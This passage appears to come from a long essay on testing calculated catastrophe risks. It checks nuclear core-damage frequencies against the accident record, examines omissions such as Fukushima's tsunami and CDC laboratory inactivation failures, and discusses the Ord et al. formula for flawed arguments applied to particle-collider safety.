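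How much weight Fouchier's precautions deserve also depends on what a regulator is approving. A committee that licenses one facility can examine its equipment and procedures, but a funder that supports the research in general takes on the risk of every laboratory that joins. If 13 laboratories matched Fouchier's estimate and a fourteenth had the general level 3 rate, almost all the risk would come from the fourteenth. Fouchier wanted the work to resume only in laboratories with conditions comparable to his, but outsiders can check this only if laboratories and governments publish their accident records and assessments. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, still recommended that the US health department publish more about how it assesses and reduces these risks.

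## Checking calculated nuclear accident rates against the accident record

Laboratory records are far too short to confirm an infection rate as low as Fouchier's. Nuclear engineers publish accident rates that are nearly as low, but the world's power reactors had run for more than 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2012, and the fuel in several of them had melted. This experience is enough to test some calculated rates, although the result depends on which accidents the tester counts and which reactors the calculation covers.

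### From event trees and fault trees to a core damage frequency

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each safety function, which may work or fail. A fault tree traces one of those failures back to broken parts and human errors. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent faults if they must all happen together to cause the failure, and adds them if any one fault is enough. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

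Consider an invented plant that loses outside electricity once in 20 years and has two emergency diesel generators. The fault tree for the generators contains two routes to failure:

- Each generator fails to start one time in 50, so both fail independently one time in 2,500, or 0.0004.
- Contaminated fuel from a shared tank stops both generators one time in 1,000, or 0.001.

Either route is enough to leave the plant without emergency power, and the probability of that is 0.0014. Multiplying this by 0.05 power losses per year gives 70 blackouts per million reactor-years. A steam-driven pump can still cool the fuel until the plant's batteries run out. The event tree divides the 70 blackouts as follows.

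| Steam-driven pump | Outside electricity | Result | Per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails (5%) | Returns too late to help | Core damage | 3.5 |
| Works (95%) | Still off when the batteries run out (10%) | Core damage | 6.7 |
| Works (95%) | Returns in time (90%) | Fuel stays intact | 59.9 |

The two damaging sequences together occur about 10 times per million reactor-years, or once per 100,000. Contaminated fuel accounts for roughly 70% of that, even though each generator fails on its own far more often.

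Real assessments are much larger. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, 4,260 fault trees, and 21,730 individual faults and errors at the bottom of those trees, according to *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018). Its documentation runs to more than 10,000 pages, so only specialists can hope to check it.

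### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

In 1953 the director of statistics at General Electric's Hanford plutonium works proposed calculating the chance of a disaster from the chain of small failures that would lead to it. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, partly because its statisticians did not know the reactors and its engineers did not know statistics. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, describes another failure in the mid-1960s, when a contractor gave the Atomic Energy Commission estimates for a catastrophic accident that ran from one in 100 million per year down to one in 10,000 trillion. The Commission saw that these were far too low, blamed the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, and did not publish the report they were meant for.

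Senator Mike Gravel's request to see that report led the Commission to promise a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of more than 50 people on it from 1972, and the NRC published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The team analysed two reactors and estimated the rate of core damage at one in 20,000 reactor-years. The physicist Raju (2014) points out in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that the study also called it "significant" that some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation had produced no fuel melting. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one in 67 reactor-years, about 300 times the study's own figure.

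After complaints in Congress that the study sounded too certain, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the use of fault trees and event trees but not the confidence with which the study stated its results. They criticised its treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error, and said the text was so unclear that outside reviewers had struggled to follow its reasoning. According to an NRC summary, they could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the error bounds were "greatly understated". Lewis also said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had misjudged the risk in either direction, but was sure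 it had understated the uncertainty.

Defenders of the study thought it had overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could be at most 4 times too low. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, which supports Lewis on the point he cared about most. If the factor of 12 applies to the core damage rate, the true rate would be one in 240,000.

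In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of WASH-1400 and stated that it did not regard the study's overall risk figures as reliable. Two months later, the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the control panel indicated that the valve was closed. Designers had worried more about large pipe breaks, but WASH-1400 had found that small leaks of this kind contributed more to the risk than experts had thought. Using the trees, the study had therefore identified an important type of accident, even though no one could confirm its overall risk figures.

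### Which accidents to count

After three reactors melted at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, several researchers estimated accident rates directly from the accident record, dividing the number of past accidents by the number of reactor-years. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016), Siu, Stutzke and colleagues collected these estimates for the NRC and found that they ranged from about 1 to 20 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. The highest figures came from the physicist Thomas Cochran. The table compares some of these counts with Raju's and with a stricter one from Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues' *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (2018).

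| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011: any reactor ever connected to a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 7.6 |
| Raju: commercial reactors, including small melts | 8 | 15,247 | 5.2 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 3.9 |
| Wheatley and colleagues: severe damage at commercial reactors | 5 | 15,000 | 3.3 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 15,000 | 2.0 |
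| Cochran, 2011: boiling-water reactors with two types of containment, including Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 16 |
| US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 2.6 |

The accident rates estimated from worldwide counts differ by less than a factor of four. Most of the counts end around 2012. With more than 400 reactors in operation, another decade without an accident would lower the rates by about a fifth.

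Much of the difference comes from the definition of core damage. Raju includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Wheatley and colleagues leave out the French accidents because only about 50 kg of more than 100 tonnes of fuel melted in the first, and only one of more than 1,000 fuel channels melted in the second. They leave out Greifswald, which Raju lists as a partial meltdown, because they say the fuel overheated but did not melt. US risk assessments use "core damage" for a state in which the material released from the fuel could seriously affect public health if it escaped. The stricter count of five is therefore fairer to compare with the rates those assessments calculate.

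Whether to count Fukushima as one accident or three depends on what is being calculated. Raju calls a single count incorrect, and he is right for an average accident rate, because each of the three reactors contributed its own reactor-years to the total. But three is too many for a statistical test that assumes independent accidents, since one tsunami disabled all three reactors.

Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three also affects how much safer reactors appear to have become. By Raju's running totals, the industry had accumulated about 5,100 reactor-years by 1989, a period that included the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Fukushima was the only severe accident in the next 10,200 reactor-years. The rate therefore fell from about 4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years to 1 if Fukushima counts once, but only to 3 if it counts three times.

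Counting accidents also treats them all as equally bad. According to Siu and colleagues, Three Mile Island released about 0.55 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine and Chernobyl released about 1.2 million. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette studied both the number and the severity of nuclear accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). A related statistical paper, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), describes the financial losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). It estimates α at about 0.4, so a loss ten times as large is only about 2.5 times rarer. When α is below 1, the theoretical average loss is infinite, and in practice the largest possible accident determines the expected harm. The paper concludes that the very largest accidents, which it calls "dragon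 kings", are even larger than this distribution predicts, but it bases this on only about 20 large losses.

### What a Poisson test can reject

Suppose that a set of assessments implies an average of 2 core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. Over 15,000 reactor-years, the expected number is 15,000 × 0.00002 = 0.3. If accidents are independent, the probability of exactly k accidents when the expected number is m follows the Poisson distribution:

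P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

If the expected number of accidents, m, is 0.3, the chance of no accident is 74.1%, of one 22.2%, of two 3.3%, and of three or more about 0.4%. The stricter count gives three accidents, treating Fukushima as one, so either something very unlikely happened or the true average was higher than 2 in 100,000. The same calculation gives very different results for other predictions.

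| Predicted core damage rate | Expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 per million (one new French design) | 0.01 | 1 in 5 million |
| 20 per million (the example above) | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| 50 per million (WASH-1400) | 0.75 | 4% |
| 100 per million (US assessments of the mid-1990s) | 1.5 | 19% |

WASH-1400's figure fits the world record poorly but fits the US record much better, and US reactors are more like the two it studied. US reactors had one core damage accident in 3,840 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in that time is about 17%. At the rate of one in 240,000 implied by the defenders' correction, the chance would be 1.6%.

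Siu and colleagues object to all such comparisons. They argue that dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that plants are "exchangeable", meaning that they all have the same design and operating conditions, and that these never change. Calculated rates for US boiling-water reactors alone range from about 4 to 80 per million reactor-years, depending on the equipment and the site. Operators have also made many changes since Three Mile Island. These NRC analysts therefore consider global rates too coarse for regulatory decisions, although they accept that assessors should re-examine their methods if those rates differ greatly from the calculated ones.

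The objection is sound for a single plant, but the Poisson test does not require identical plants. Even if accident rates differ between reactors or change from year to year, the total number of independent accidents still follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean is the sum of the expected numbers for each reactor in each year. A low average prediction can therefore fail the test no matter how much the reactors differ. However, the predictions must cover the same reactors and years as the accidents, and nobody has assessments of comparable quality for every early reactor or for the Soviet ones.

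For the same reason, a failed test does not prove that the calculated rate is wrong for a particular plant. Even if the average for all past reactors was far above 2 in 100,000, one modern plant on a site without serious floods or earthquakes could be well below that average. The plant's own history is too short to show whether it is, because 40 years without an accident at one reactor are compatible with a rate as high as one in 13 a year.

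The Siu report adds that risk assessments "do not make predictions", any more than knowing the odds of a dice roll predicts the next roll. One accident at a plant with a low calculated rate does not refute that rate. But too many double sixes in a long series of rolls are good reason to inspect the dice, and calculated rates for hundreds of reactors over decades can be tested in the same way.

### Raju's case against the manufacturers

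Raju applied a similar test to the rates that manufacturers publish for new designs. Areva claimed 7.08 core damage accidents per ten million reactor-years for its European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), and Westinghouse 5.09 for its AP1000. Indian officials gave 1 for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Instead of asking how likely the accidents were at each rate, he asked how likely each rate was given the accidents. He treated every rate as equally plausible at the outset and used Bayes' theorem to update that judgment on the record. For a small claimed rate r, the probability that the true rate is no higher than r after n accidents in T reactor-years is approximately

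(r × T)^(n+1) ÷ (n + 1)!

For the EPR, r × T is about 0.011, and with six accidents the formula gives about 3 in a billion billion. Raju concluded that the record had conclusively falsified the industry's claims.

This result holds if the EPR's figure applies to the reactors that have already run. But Areva claimed it only for a new design, so refuting it from the old reactors' record requires an assumption about how much safer a new design could be. Raju recognised the problem and repeated the calculation with an accident rate that falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. The probability for the EPR rose to about 1 in 100 billion, and he took this as confirming the original result.

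But Raju also assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer since the first commercial ones. Under that limit, the accident rate in his model at the end of the record can be at most about 12 times lower than the historical average, whereas Areva's figure is about 550 times lower. The assumption therefore nearly ruled out Areva's claim before he included any accident data. Raju notes that readers can choose a different limit, and a reader who allows a thousandfold improvement would get a much less decisive answer. His comparison still shows how large an improvement the manufacturers claim, and that no operating record yet supports it.

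The argument is much stronger when the prediction and the record concern the same machine. In Raju's example, Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in ten million flight-hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. At Boeing's estimated rate, the expected number of incidents in that time was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about one in 74,000.

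Raju also infers from reactor manufacturers' behaviour that they do not believe their own figures. At the accident rate claimed for Kudankulam, insuring a reactor against the maximum compensation under Indian law, about 25 billion rupees, should cost roughly 2,500 rupees a year. Yet foreign suppliers refused to sell reactors to India unless the law freed them from liability. He may be right, but they could also have refused because they feared lawsuits beyond the legal limit, or because a single claim could ruin them, however unlikely the accident.

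### Using near misses to measure recent safety

Severe accidents are too rare to show directly whether reactors have become safer, but near misses are more common. The 2011 tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a plant about 10 km south of the reactors that melted down, but one of its outside power lines survived and the operators kept the fuel cool. Analysts call such an event a precursor and estimate the probability that it would have ended in core damage. They then add up these probabilities, so twenty precursors with a 1 in 1,000 chance each count as 0.02 accidents. Dividing the total by the number of reactor-years gives an accident rate.

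Wheatley and colleagues found that the US accident rate fell by about two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island. They estimate 0.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years from 1980 onwards, which is close to the average of 0.5 in recent US risk assessments and much lower than the worldwide rate from past accidents. This is notable support for those assessments because Sornette, a co-author, had also worked on the accident statistics that cast doubt on the industry's figures.

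The support is only partly independent. The probability assigned to each US precursor comes from the regulator's risk models, so an error in those models affects both sides of the comparison. For other countries, the team had to convert scores on an international severity scale into rough probabilities. Precursors also give little warning of rare extreme events. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the estimate is 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years without the events of March 2011 and 13.5 with them.

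### Whether the calculation is biased low

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the method itself makes calculated rates too low. In their account, analysts multiply the rate of initiating events by the fraction of time that the safeguards are out of action. This is correct only if the safeguards are no more likely to be out of action when an initiating event arrives than at any other time. In general,

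core damage frequency = (rate of initiating events × average unavailability of safeguards) + covariance,

where the covariance measures the tendency of initiating events and failed safeguards to coincide. An initiating event may break a working safeguard but will not repair a broken one, so they conclude that the covariance cannot be negative. Leaving it out can only lower the result.

A single event can disable several backups at once, as when a broken pipe floods both emergency pumps. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 generators. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent one in ten chance of failing in a given year, losing 12 in the same year would happen about once in 100 billion years.

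Wortman and colleagues describe a real danger but overstate how often assessors ignore it. An analyst can treat a flood as an initiating event and count the equipment it would disable as failed from the start. The Leibstadt assessment includes 26 earthquakes, 25 internal floods and 66 fires as separate initiating events, along with 350 groups of components that a common cause could disable. The bias therefore comes from connections that assessors overlook or underestimate. Other errors can raise the calculated accident rate. According to Siu and colleagues, early assessments relied on expert judgment for the frequency of initiating events, and later operating data showed that those estimates were too high.

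Wortman and colleagues are more convincing when they say that nobody can measure the missing term, because it concerns accidents that have hardly ever happened. The uncertainty ranges in published assessments also omit it, since these ranges typically span a factor of ten or more but usually reflect only uncertain inputs, not model error. In a 1990 study of five US plants, NRC analysts advised caution about any core damage frequency below one in 100,000 reactor-years. All the manufacturers' figures that Raju discusses are below that level.

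### Similar reactors, different calculated rates

Comparing similar plants in two countries makes the effect of modelling choices easier to see. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 11 Japanese pressurised-water reactors with US reactors of the same type and generation. They considered only accidents that start inside the plant during normal operation, and removed internal flooding from the US figures where they could. The calculated accident rates for the Japanese reactors range from 0.75 to 4.3 per million reactor-years and average 2.5. Narukawa and colleagues put the gap at about one order of magnitude, but the US units in their list average about 18 per million, a sevenfold difference. Two of the Japanese reactors, at Takahama, have a lower calculated rate than a newer Japanese-designed reactor once planned for Texas.

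Japanese operators added emergency equipment after Fukushima, but an earlier assessment found that the largest addition, a separate backup facility, only about halved the calculated accident rate. Some Japanese plants switch cooling-water sources automatically or have an extra relief valve, but so do some American ones. Japanese assessors use lower failure rates than American assessors for several important components, including diesel generators and pumps, and some differ by as much as a factor of ten. Narukawa and colleagues could not say how much each cause contributes, because they did not rerun the models with common data. They conclude that the low Japanese figures reflect assumptions and modelling choices as well as equipment, and should not be read as direct measures of safety.

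The Fukushima accident cannot be used to check these figures, because they exclude tsunamis and earthquakes. But changes in the Japanese estimates are another reason for caution. At many of the plants, the rates calculated since the accident are higher than those calculated in 2004, despite the added equipment, whereas US estimates have generally fallen since the 1990s. The earlier Japanese assessments probably left out risks or used data that were too favourable.

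Differences this large can affect decisions. International guidelines call for a core damage frequency of no more than one in 10,000 reactor-years at existing plants. The average of recent US assessments is half that limit, while counts of accidents at commercial reactors worldwide give a rate two to five times the limit. A regulator applying the limit to a particular plant has good reason to prefer an assessment of that plant to a worldwide average, but would also need to know whether the plant's figure would still be low if it were calculated with another country's data and assumptions.

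## Finding the accidents and errors an assessment leaves out

Before the 2011 tsunami, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) put the core damage frequency of its Fukushima reactors at about one per million reactor-years at full power. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its study of the accident, notes that TEPCO had counted only accidents that begin inside the plant, which left out earthquakes and tsunamis. The figure therefore could not have been the total accident rate, even if TEPCO had calculated it correctly.

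### Why an incomplete list gives a lower bound

If an assessment adds up n accident sequences with rates f1 to fn, the true total is

F = f1 + f2 + … + fn + u,

where u is the combined rate of everything missing from the list. A rate cannot be negative, so the true total is at least as high as the listed sum. For this reason Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk requires a "complete" set of scenarios, which in practice means all the important ones.

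The bound holds only if the listed rates are right. An assessor who overestimates how often pumps fail may publish a figure that is too high, even with scenarios missing. But a missing scenario can matter far more than such an error. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a US think tank, points to evidence that large tsunamis had flooded the region around Fukushima Daiichi about once every thousand years. If only one in ten of them would have damaged a reactor's core, that makes one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, or 100 times the combined rate of all the accidents TEPCO listed.

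### The tsunami at Fukushima

When the magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, and according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 2*, all the key cooling and containment equipment still worked. The tsunami then disabled nearly all the emergency generators. TEPCO had considered that a reactor might lose power, but it assessed each reactor separately and assumed that a neighbouring one could supply electricity. Unit 5 did draw on a working generator in Unit 6, but Units 1, 2 and 3, which melted down, got no electricity from their neighbours. The assumption was reasonable for a breakdown at one reactor, but not for a flood that could disable generators across the whole site.

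Japanese assessors had professional guidelines for calculating earthquake risk from 2006, but none for tsunamis. Official earthquake forecasts also made a very large tsunami seem unlikely. The main study, the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), reports that the national hazard map divided north-eastern Japan into five zones and did not allow for several rupturing together. The map put the largest earthquake off Fukushima at magnitude 7.7 to 8.0. The 2011 earthquake was 30 to 90 times as large by the measure seismologists now use, which combines the area of the fault with how far it slips. Studies published in 2007 and 2008 had suggested that magnitude 9 was possible wherever one tectonic plate slides beneath another, but Japan's disaster planners do not appear to have considered them.

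TEPCO had a more direct warning in 2008, when its own simulations suggested that it had seriously underestimated the tsunami risk. The Carnegie Endowment found that the company did not follow up on the simulations and did not report them to the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. Because the risk calculation left out tsunamis, the new results did not change the calculated accident rate.

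The Onagawa plant was about 80 km from the epicentre, closer than Fukushima Daiichi at about 150 km. The tsunami at Onagawa was 13 metres high, but the main part of the plant stood higher. Two of its generators stopped because their cooling pumps flooded, but three others kept running, and all its reactors were safely cold by the next morning. A regulator would therefore have learned more from comparing the height of a plausible wave with the height of the site than from refining the pump data further.

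### Material that left containment at the CDC

Estimates of laboratory escape usually begin with a worker who catches an infection in the laboratory where the pathogen is meant to be handled. But in June 2014, an error at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention endangered people in other laboratories. A level 3 laboratory had prepared anthrax samples for use in less protected level 2 laboratories. Its staff checked whether the bacteria were dead and sent the samples out after seeing no growth for 24 hours, although the colleagues whose procedure they had borrowed waited 48 hours.

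According to the CDC (2014), a scientist meant to destroy the test plates after the first day, but had trouble opening the door of the sterilising machine and put them back in the incubator. The mistake came to light a week later, when another scientist found anthrax growing on one of the plates. The agency concluded that nobody would have discovered the incident if the first scientist had destroyed the plates as planned.

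Thomas Frieden, the CDC's director, told Congress that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, about half of whom turned out not to be at risk. He also said in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that nobody showed symptoms. The samples sent out had been treated for much longer than the one that grew, so the CDC thought it extremely unlikely that anyone had encountered live anthrax. But because staff believed the bacteria were dead, several safeguards were missing at once. Staff in the level 2 laboratories worked without respirators, and nobody had a reason to watch for symptoms or offer treatment.

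The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in 2006. Afterwards it introduced new checks for shipments of DNA from dangerous bacteria and required a senior scientist to sign for them. The 2014 samples were not DNA shipments, and the staff did not follow those procedures. The new procedures guarded against a repeat of the 2006 accident, but not against the more general error of trusting an inadequate test.

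In a separate incident in March 2014, a CDC laboratory sent the Department of Agriculture a mild flu strain that it had accidentally contaminated with H5N1 bird flu. In its August review, the CDC (2014) found that staff had handled the virus only under conditions suitable for H5N1, so it probably endangered nobody. But the recipients didn't discover the contamination until May, and the CDC's leaders didn't hear of it until July. Fouchier's chain of factors includes prompt treatment with drugs and quarantine, which would have come far too late if someone had caught the virus.

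Nobody knows how often laboratories fail to inactivate dangerous pathogens completely. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports that the federal programme for these pathogens knew of 10 such failures between 2003 and 2015, and that GAO found 11 more. The programme's reporting form had no question about them until 2017, so a base rate calculated from its records would have been less than half the rate based on all known cases. A count of incidents also leaves out their size. CIDRAP's *GAO finds 11 more breaches at high-security labs* describes how one US military laboratory sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over 12 years. A count can include accidents that nobody had imagined, but only if people notice and report them.

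### Checking the list

No assessor can prove that a list of scenarios is complete, but five checks would have found the gaps described above.

| What to look for | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared causes | Which single event or mistaken belief would defeat several safeguards? | One tsunami disabled generators at several reactors |
| Outside events | What could reach the site from outside, and does the figure include it? | TEPCO left out earthquakes and tsunamis |
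| Human action after the first failure | What must people notice, decide and report, and how quickly? | News of the H5N1 contamination took weeks to reach the CDC's leaders |
| Deliberate acts | Who could cause harm on purpose, and which safeguards could they avoid? | An approved worker could steal a virus |
| Material leaving the site | Who confirms that it is safe, and what happens if they are wrong? | Live anthrax may have reached level 2 laboratories |

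Incident reports help to find what an assessment leaves out because they record what happens when people break rules or equipment has hidden faults. Lochbaum's *Failing the Grade* (2000), a critique of US reactor assessments for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared such reports with the assessors' assumptions. The assessors assumed that plants always meet safety requirements and that designs have no faults, but operators reported more than a thousand violations a year and hundreds of design faults. These totals are hard to interpret, since many violations may have little effect on the accident rate and the failure data may already reflect some of them. Lochbaum's clearer example is used fuel in storage pools. The assessments covered only damage to the reactor core, so better data would not have added the risk from the pools.

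Deliberate acts are the hardest to add to an assessment. In the National Academies proceedings of the 2014 symposium, the microbiologist David Relman called deliberate misuse plausible and warned that others could use the results in less secure laboratories. Assessors cannot estimate the rate of such acts from accident records. The failure probabilities for accidents do not apply either, because a thief can choose the weakest safeguard. Assessors who cannot estimate the risk of misuse can at least label their figure as covering accidents only.

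For each omitted scenario the checks find, the assessor looks for a rough upper limit on its rate and compares it with the margin, which is the regulator's threshold minus the calculated figure. Suppose the threshold is one in a million per year and the calculated figure 3 in 100 billion. An extra scenario at one in 100 million would raise the estimate more than 300-fold without affecting the decision, while one at two in a million would reverse it. Several small scenarios can also together exceed the margin. If the assessor cannot show that an omitted scenario fits within the margin, someone must model it properly or add a safeguard against it before the regulator can rely on the figure.

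### Allowing for flaws that nobody has found

The checks find only omissions that somebody thinks of. To allow for the rest, assessors can use the formula from Ord and colleagues. It multiplies the calculated risk by the probability that the argument behind it is sound, then adds the probability that the argument is flawed multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is.

Take Fouchier's figure of 3 in 100 billion per laboratory-year. Suppose that his argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that in that case the yearly risk is one in 10,000. Then

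P(disaster) = (3 × 10^−11 × 0.99) + (10^−4 × 0.01) ≈ 10^−6,

or about one in a million. The second term is more than 30,000 times as large as the first. Lowering the calculated figure another thousandfold would leave the total almost unchanged, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

The fallback probability is the hardest number to justify, but for the flu laboratories there is at least a rival estimate. Without Fouchier's adjustments, the calculation returns to Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of roughly one in 10,000 to one in 850. The example uses the bottom of that range. Using the top would give about 12 in a million.

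But few flaws would cancel all of Fouchier's adjustments. Suppose there is a 5% chance that quarantine, which he credits with a hundredfold reduction, has no effect. The risk would then be 3 in a billion, and a 5% chance of that adds only 1.5 in 10 billion to the total. A fallback of one in 10,000 suits only a flaw that defeats nearly every safeguard, such as live virus leaving containment under the wrong label. An assessor can therefore list several specific flaws, each with its own probability and fallback. This still requires judgment, but critics can dispute each number separately.

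### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected at most 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

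A study of biomedical journals estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so this range can be treated as a minimum for the frequency of errors. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

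These figures suggest that a 1% chance of some flaw is a modest estimate, but the formula uses the chance of a flaw large enough to change the risk greatly. Most rounding errors are too small to do that. Three of the laboratory-escape papers discussed earlier contain arithmetic or printing errors, none of which changed a result by more than a factor of ten. Even a tenfold error would not bring Fouchier's figure near one in a million. The omissions behind Castle Bravo and Fukushima are better guides to the errors that matter, but nobody has counted how many assessments avoided such omissions.

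### The particle-collider safety case

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their main test. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000, some people feared that it would produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon and stars survive. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the laboratory's safety review, found no reason to delay. Another team calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that team's argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

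Reviewers did find errors. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) first objected to how physicists had described their results. The second team's figure was an upper bound, the highest risk compatible with the evidence, and the true risk could well be zero. The team concluded from its bound of 2 in 100 million per decade that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but a risk at that bound would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Kent also multiplied the ten-year bound by six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill that many people.

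After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a deeper problem in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They argued instead from the ages of planets and stars and from how late the Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that collider experiments carry a risk below one in a trillion per year.

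In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the Earth's formation date is evidence about the risk only if a disaster can also stop planets from forming later. This objection is strong for strangelets but weaker for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state, which would also prevent later planets from forming. Tegmark and Bostrom needed their argument most for vacuum decay. Kent also noted that their paper, which corrected an earlier safety argument, assumed natural collisions to be at least 1,000 times as likely as the collider to trigger a disaster. The most cautious assumptions reduce that factor to 10, which would raise their bound on the risk a hundredfold, to one in 10 billion.

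For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable death toll. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million, given a world population of 6.5 billion. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for a figure that low and asked for further analysis. But they had no basis for a higher figure either, because there is no accident record or rival estimate to derive one from. Their calculation shows how much CERN's argument had to establish, but it doesn't estimate the collider's risk.

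*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's safety assessors, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. A calculated risk that small adds nothing noticeable to the total risk, so only the chance of a mistake in the argument matters.

### Whether the formula would condemn every safe activity

If a funding agency applied the same 1% and one in 10,000 to every proposal, the estimated risk of each would be one in a million or slightly more. With a limit of one in a million, the agency would have to reject them all, including a study of harmless soil bacteria. The formula is useful only if the fallback reflects how the activity could cause a disaster.

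Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil to show that unknown risks can cancel. No plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery. Someone may be wrong about how the draw works, and it may even be rigged, but they have no reason to think it favours one particular player. That player's chance of winning if the model is wrong therefore equals the original estimate, so doubt about the model doesn't change it. An altered flu virus is different because we know how an infected worker could start a pandemic, and most overlooked failures would make that more likely.

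If the calculated risk is 10%, a flaw in the assessment could just as well mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. Ord and colleagues also considered whether their own method might be mistaken. If there is a 90% chance that readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion as it stands, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million.

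A higher risk estimate does not by itself rule out an experiment. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire hardly matters, and even when the danger is a pandemic, the regulator has to consider the benefits. Kent accepted that stricter standards might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, but he thought that further theory and cautious preliminary tests could have substantially reduced the bounds on collider risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the related worry that people could block any activity by telling a sufficiently terrible story about it, and replies that this does not apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That reply does not cover a laboratory with an estimated risk of one in a million, so the regulator still needs a reasoned fallback for such cases.

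### Independent lines of argument

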